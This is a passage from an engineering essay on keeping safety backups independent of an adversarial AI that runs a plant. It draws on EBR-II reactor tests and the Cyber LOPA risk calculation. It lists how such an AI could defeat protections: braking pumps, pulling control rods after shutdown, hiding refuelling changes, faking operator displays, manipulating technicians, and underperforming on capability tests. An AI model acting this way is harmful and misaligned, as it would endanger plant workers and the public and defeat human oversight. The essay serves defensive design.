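If the pumps had stopped much faster in one of the high-power tests, the special trip would have had to keep temperatures within limits. Even the 95 seconds depended on electrical equipment. The engineers had upgraded the pump controls so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set, a heavy spinning machine whose stored energy kept the pump turning after the power went off. An AI that could disconnect the set or brake the pump would remove much of the time the passive shutdown needs. A heavy flywheel fixed to the pump shaft would be harder to defeat, as long as the AI could not brake the pump.

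The control rods are a more direct threat. Planchon and colleagues found that a rod moving out of the core could easily overpower the effects that shut the reactor down. If this happened after the power and flow had fallen, the normal trips for such an event would not have been effective. The team removed the danger by cutting the electricity to the rods' motors while leaving the rods free to drop in an emergency.

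EBR-II normally used those rods to regulate its power, a job a plant might give an AI. An adversarial AI could stop the pumps, wait for the reactor to shut itself down, and then pull the rods out. A designer could guard against this with a hardwired device that cuts power to the rod motors when the flow drops. The device would need its own flow measurement, so the passive feature would no longer be free of sensors.

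Chang and colleagues proposed to reduce the need for rods. They planned to control EBR-II between 40 and 100 per cent power with coolant flow and the turbine valves, without moving the rods. Reactors designed to work this way could have rods too weak to raise the power to a dangerous level.

But this moves some of the danger to the coolant controls. If the secondary pump speeds up too much, it sends colder sodium back towards the core, which raises the power. Chang and colleagues thought this the most severe of the controller failures they examined. Starting from low power and flow, it could overheat the reactor if a temperature trip also failed. They considered that combination very unlikely, and slow enough for operators to intervene. Both points are less reassuring when an AI can choose the starting conditions and controls what the operators' displays show. A pump that physically cannot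 exceed a safe speed would be better protection.

Other conditions change over months. The shutdown effect depends on which fuel is in the core and how it is arranged, so the EBR-II team recalculated its predictions for the actual fuel loading before each set of tests. If an AI plans the refuelling and also analyses the measurements meant to confirm the result, it could weaken the effect and hide the change. Engineers can prevent this by having people who do not use the AI take and check those measurements.

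The passive feature therefore passes the test only for a stated range of conditions. It is very hard to defeat through data or software, but it needs physical limits on how fast the pumps can stop, how strongly the rods can raise the power, and how cold the incoming sodium can get. A hardwired trip with its own sensors complements it well because the trip can stop a rise in power that expansion would not, while expansion can still protect the core from a loss of cooling if the rods jam.

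### Adding attacks to the safety calculation

Engineers in the chemical industry use a standard calculation, layer-of-protection analysis, to decide how reliable a safety system must be. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each layer of protection fails. If the result is above the plant's target, the plant needs a better safety system.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends this calculation to attacks and applies it to a simulated chemical reactor that might overflow. The reactor's protection includes a dike around the tank, which fails to contain the liquid one time in 100, and operators, who fail to intervene one time in ten. Without a safety system, the reactor would have about 113 uncontained overflows in a million years. The target is no more than one, so the safety system can fail at most once in 113 demands.

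This multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Tantawy and colleagues accept that assumption for physical faults, because plants usually separate the control and safety systems. But many plants leave a data link between the two, so an intruder who takes over the control system may be able to continue into the safety system. They calculate the chance that the safety system is compromised as:

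P(compromised) = a + bc − abc

Here a is the chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, b is the chance that an attacker takes over the control system directly, and c is the chance that the attacker can then get from there into the safety system. The estimate of b for this plant is 3.3 per cent. The table shows how much the safety system must reduce the risk under different assumptions about a and c.

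| Assumption | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|
| No attacks on either system | 113 |
| Attacks on the control system, but a perfectly secure safety system | 117 |
| a = 0.3%, c = 4.26% | 500 |
| a = 0.4%, c = 3% | 643 |

The third row gives the original design target. In the example, the engineers design a safety system with a risk reduction of 600, which meets that target. A security review then puts a and c at the values in the last row, which raise the required risk reduction to 643, so the engineers improve the system to 650. Someone who had ignored attacks would have accepted a system less than a fifth as reliable.

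In the same calculation, attacks alone put the plant above its target if a direct attack succeeds more than about 0.67 per cent of the time. Even a safety system that never suffered a physical fault would then be inadequate, so the engineers would have to improve its security rather than its reliability.

The exact figures deserve much less confidence than the method. The attack probabilities come from the researchers' own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that others dispute whether anyone can estimate such numbers. Small errors matter a great deal when attacks are fairly likely to succeed. Near the limit, changing *a* by a tenth of a percentage point can change the required risk reduction by around 80 per cent.

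If the AI that runs the plant is the adversary, it already has the control system, so b is 1. Setting b to 1 in Tantawy and colleagues' formula and leaving everything else unchanged raises the requirement for a perfectly secure safety system from 117 to 230. If no direct attack can succeed, the largest tolerable value of c falls from 13.2 per cent to 0.43 per cent. A data link that looked acceptable when an intruder first had to break into the control system may therefore be much too risky when the controller itself may be the adversary.

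The example also assumes that attacks cause an overflow once a century. If the AI caused one every year, the perfectly secure safety system would need to reduce risk by a factor of 1,220. If the AI could also hide every overflow from the operators, so they never intervened, that factor would rise to 12,200. The dike would be as useful as before, because it is a passive barrier that the AI cannot switch off.

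Even these larger figures may be too optimistic, because the method still treats the safety system's physical failures as random. An AI could wait for a test or look for the condition that the system handles worst. For demands that the AI causes, engineers could replace the ordinary failure probability with q + ε, the upper limit on the chance of failure under attack.

A calculation like this requires safety and security engineers to work together, and Tantawy and colleagues propose that they take turns. The safety team identifies the hazards, the security team studies the control system, the safety team designs the safety system, and the security team then looks for attacks on that design. They repeat the last two steps until the design meets the target. Nobody can try to break into a safety system that does not exist yet, so the engineers should test their estimates again after installation.

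The nuclear industry has a standard for such cooperation, IEC 62859. According to Tantawy and colleagues, it derives from the cybersecurity standard IEC 62645 and coordinates work on safety and cybersecurity during design and operation. The five-step procedure could fit well in a review under that standard, because the safety team knows which measurements a trip needs and the security team knows who can alter them. The two teams can also settle conflicts, such as when a password that keeps out an intruder might delay an operator in an emergency.

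### What independence costs

Keeping a backup hidden from the AI makes an attack harder, but it can also make the backup harder to test. Suppose an unnoticed fault disables the backup once every 100 years on average. If technicians test it every month, such a fault lasts half a month on average, and the backup is out of action about 0.04 per cent of the time. If they test it only once a year to avoid revealing its schedule, the figure rises 12-fold, to 0.5 per cent.

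Secrecy is usually the wrong way to achieve independence by reach, though. If the AI cannot create a condition in which the backup fails, technicians can test the backup as often as they like and publish the results. EBR-II supports this, since testing revealed how the core would respond without making it easier to defeat. Planchon and colleagues also found that small, safe changes in flow and temperature reliably indicated how the full-power tests would turn out. A plant could repeat those small tests regularly without stopping its pumps at full power each time.

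The timing of a test may still need to be kept secret. Testing one train at a time reduces the problem without secrecy, but the plant then needs more trains than it otherwise would.

Separate sensors also cost money. Laszka and colleagues divide the cost of protection into charges for each extra device and each additional type of device, plus the cost of making each type harder to attack. A second type of sensor may be expensive even if the plant buys only a few, since it could need its own spare parts, tools and training. In case studies of water and transport systems, they found that planning redundancy, diversity and stronger devices together could reduce the risk at the same total cost. For instance, four new sensors may be poor value if a trusted method of calibrating three existing ones would achieve nearly as much.

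More sensors can also mean more needless trips. If the backup trips on one sensor that falsely reads high once every 20 years, the plant gets an extra shutdown about that often. With three such sensors and two-out-of-three voting, the backup trips only when at least two read high. If technicians repair a faulty sensor within a day and the sensors fail independently, two will be faulty at the same time only about once in 24,000 years. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of sensors, would make this much more frequent, but voting should still remove most of the needless trips that single faults would cause.

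Voting cannot prevent every needless trip. Engineers may have to set the limit closer to normal operation so that the backup can stop a fast, deliberate rise in temperature, and ordinary fluctuations in a sensor's readings may then cross it. Xia's independent check on an electricity network rejected more than a fifth of safe requests for a similar reason. Whether a plant should accept the extra shutdowns depends on the hazard, because they are easier to justify for a reactor core than for a pump that the owner can replace in a week.

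### Claims that go out of date

The most general objection is that no channel is wholly out of the AI's reach. The AI can always change the plant, and somebody has to install, calibrate and repair the backup. That person might follow the AI's instructions without realising it.

A graded claim partly answers this because it covers only an adversary with stated limits, such as an AI that has no data connection to the backup and no influence over the technicians who maintain it. Others can check the claim, compare it with another backup's, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

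But a claim of this kind describes the adversary at only one time. The value of ε has to cover every strategy open to the AI. If the AI becomes more capable, it gains new strategies and keeps the old ones, so the smallest ε that covers them all can only rise or stay the same. The backup may therefore become less independent even if its wiring hasn't changed.

Suppose the engineers' claim relies on the AI needing 100 years, at its present speed, to find a condition that defeats the backup. If that speed doubles every year, the AI will do 63 years' worth of the search in the first six years and finish in the seventh. A reactor may operate for 40 years or more, so the claim would hold for only a small part of its life.

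An AI's capability is also harder to inspect than equipment. An engineer can confirm that no cable enters a cabinet, but a test of the AI shows only what it did on that occasion, and an adversarial AI may have a reason to do badly. Engineers should therefore avoid claims that depend on the AI being unable to work something out, for the same reason that Kerckhoffs did not want a cipher to depend on the enemy's ignorance.

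Claims based on physical limits should last longer, but they depend on people too. Leaving out a cable protects the backup only until someone connects one, and a more persuasive AI may be better at giving a technician a plausible reason to do so. A plant can make this harder by requiring staff who do not take advice from the AI to approve any new connection. But this requirement also prevents the AI from doing work the owner may have bought it for.

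A claim of independence should therefore list the changes that would end it, including a new version of the AI, a new permission or tool, a new data link, and a change in the emergency procedures. The engineers would repeat the assessment before any such change takes effect. This may be difficult if the AI's supplier issues updates every few weeks and a safety review takes months. The owner would then have to delay the updates or choose backups whose independence does not depend on how capable the AI is. For example, if the AI has no way to brake a pump with a heavy flywheel, the pump will take just as long to stop under a new version of the AI as under the old one.
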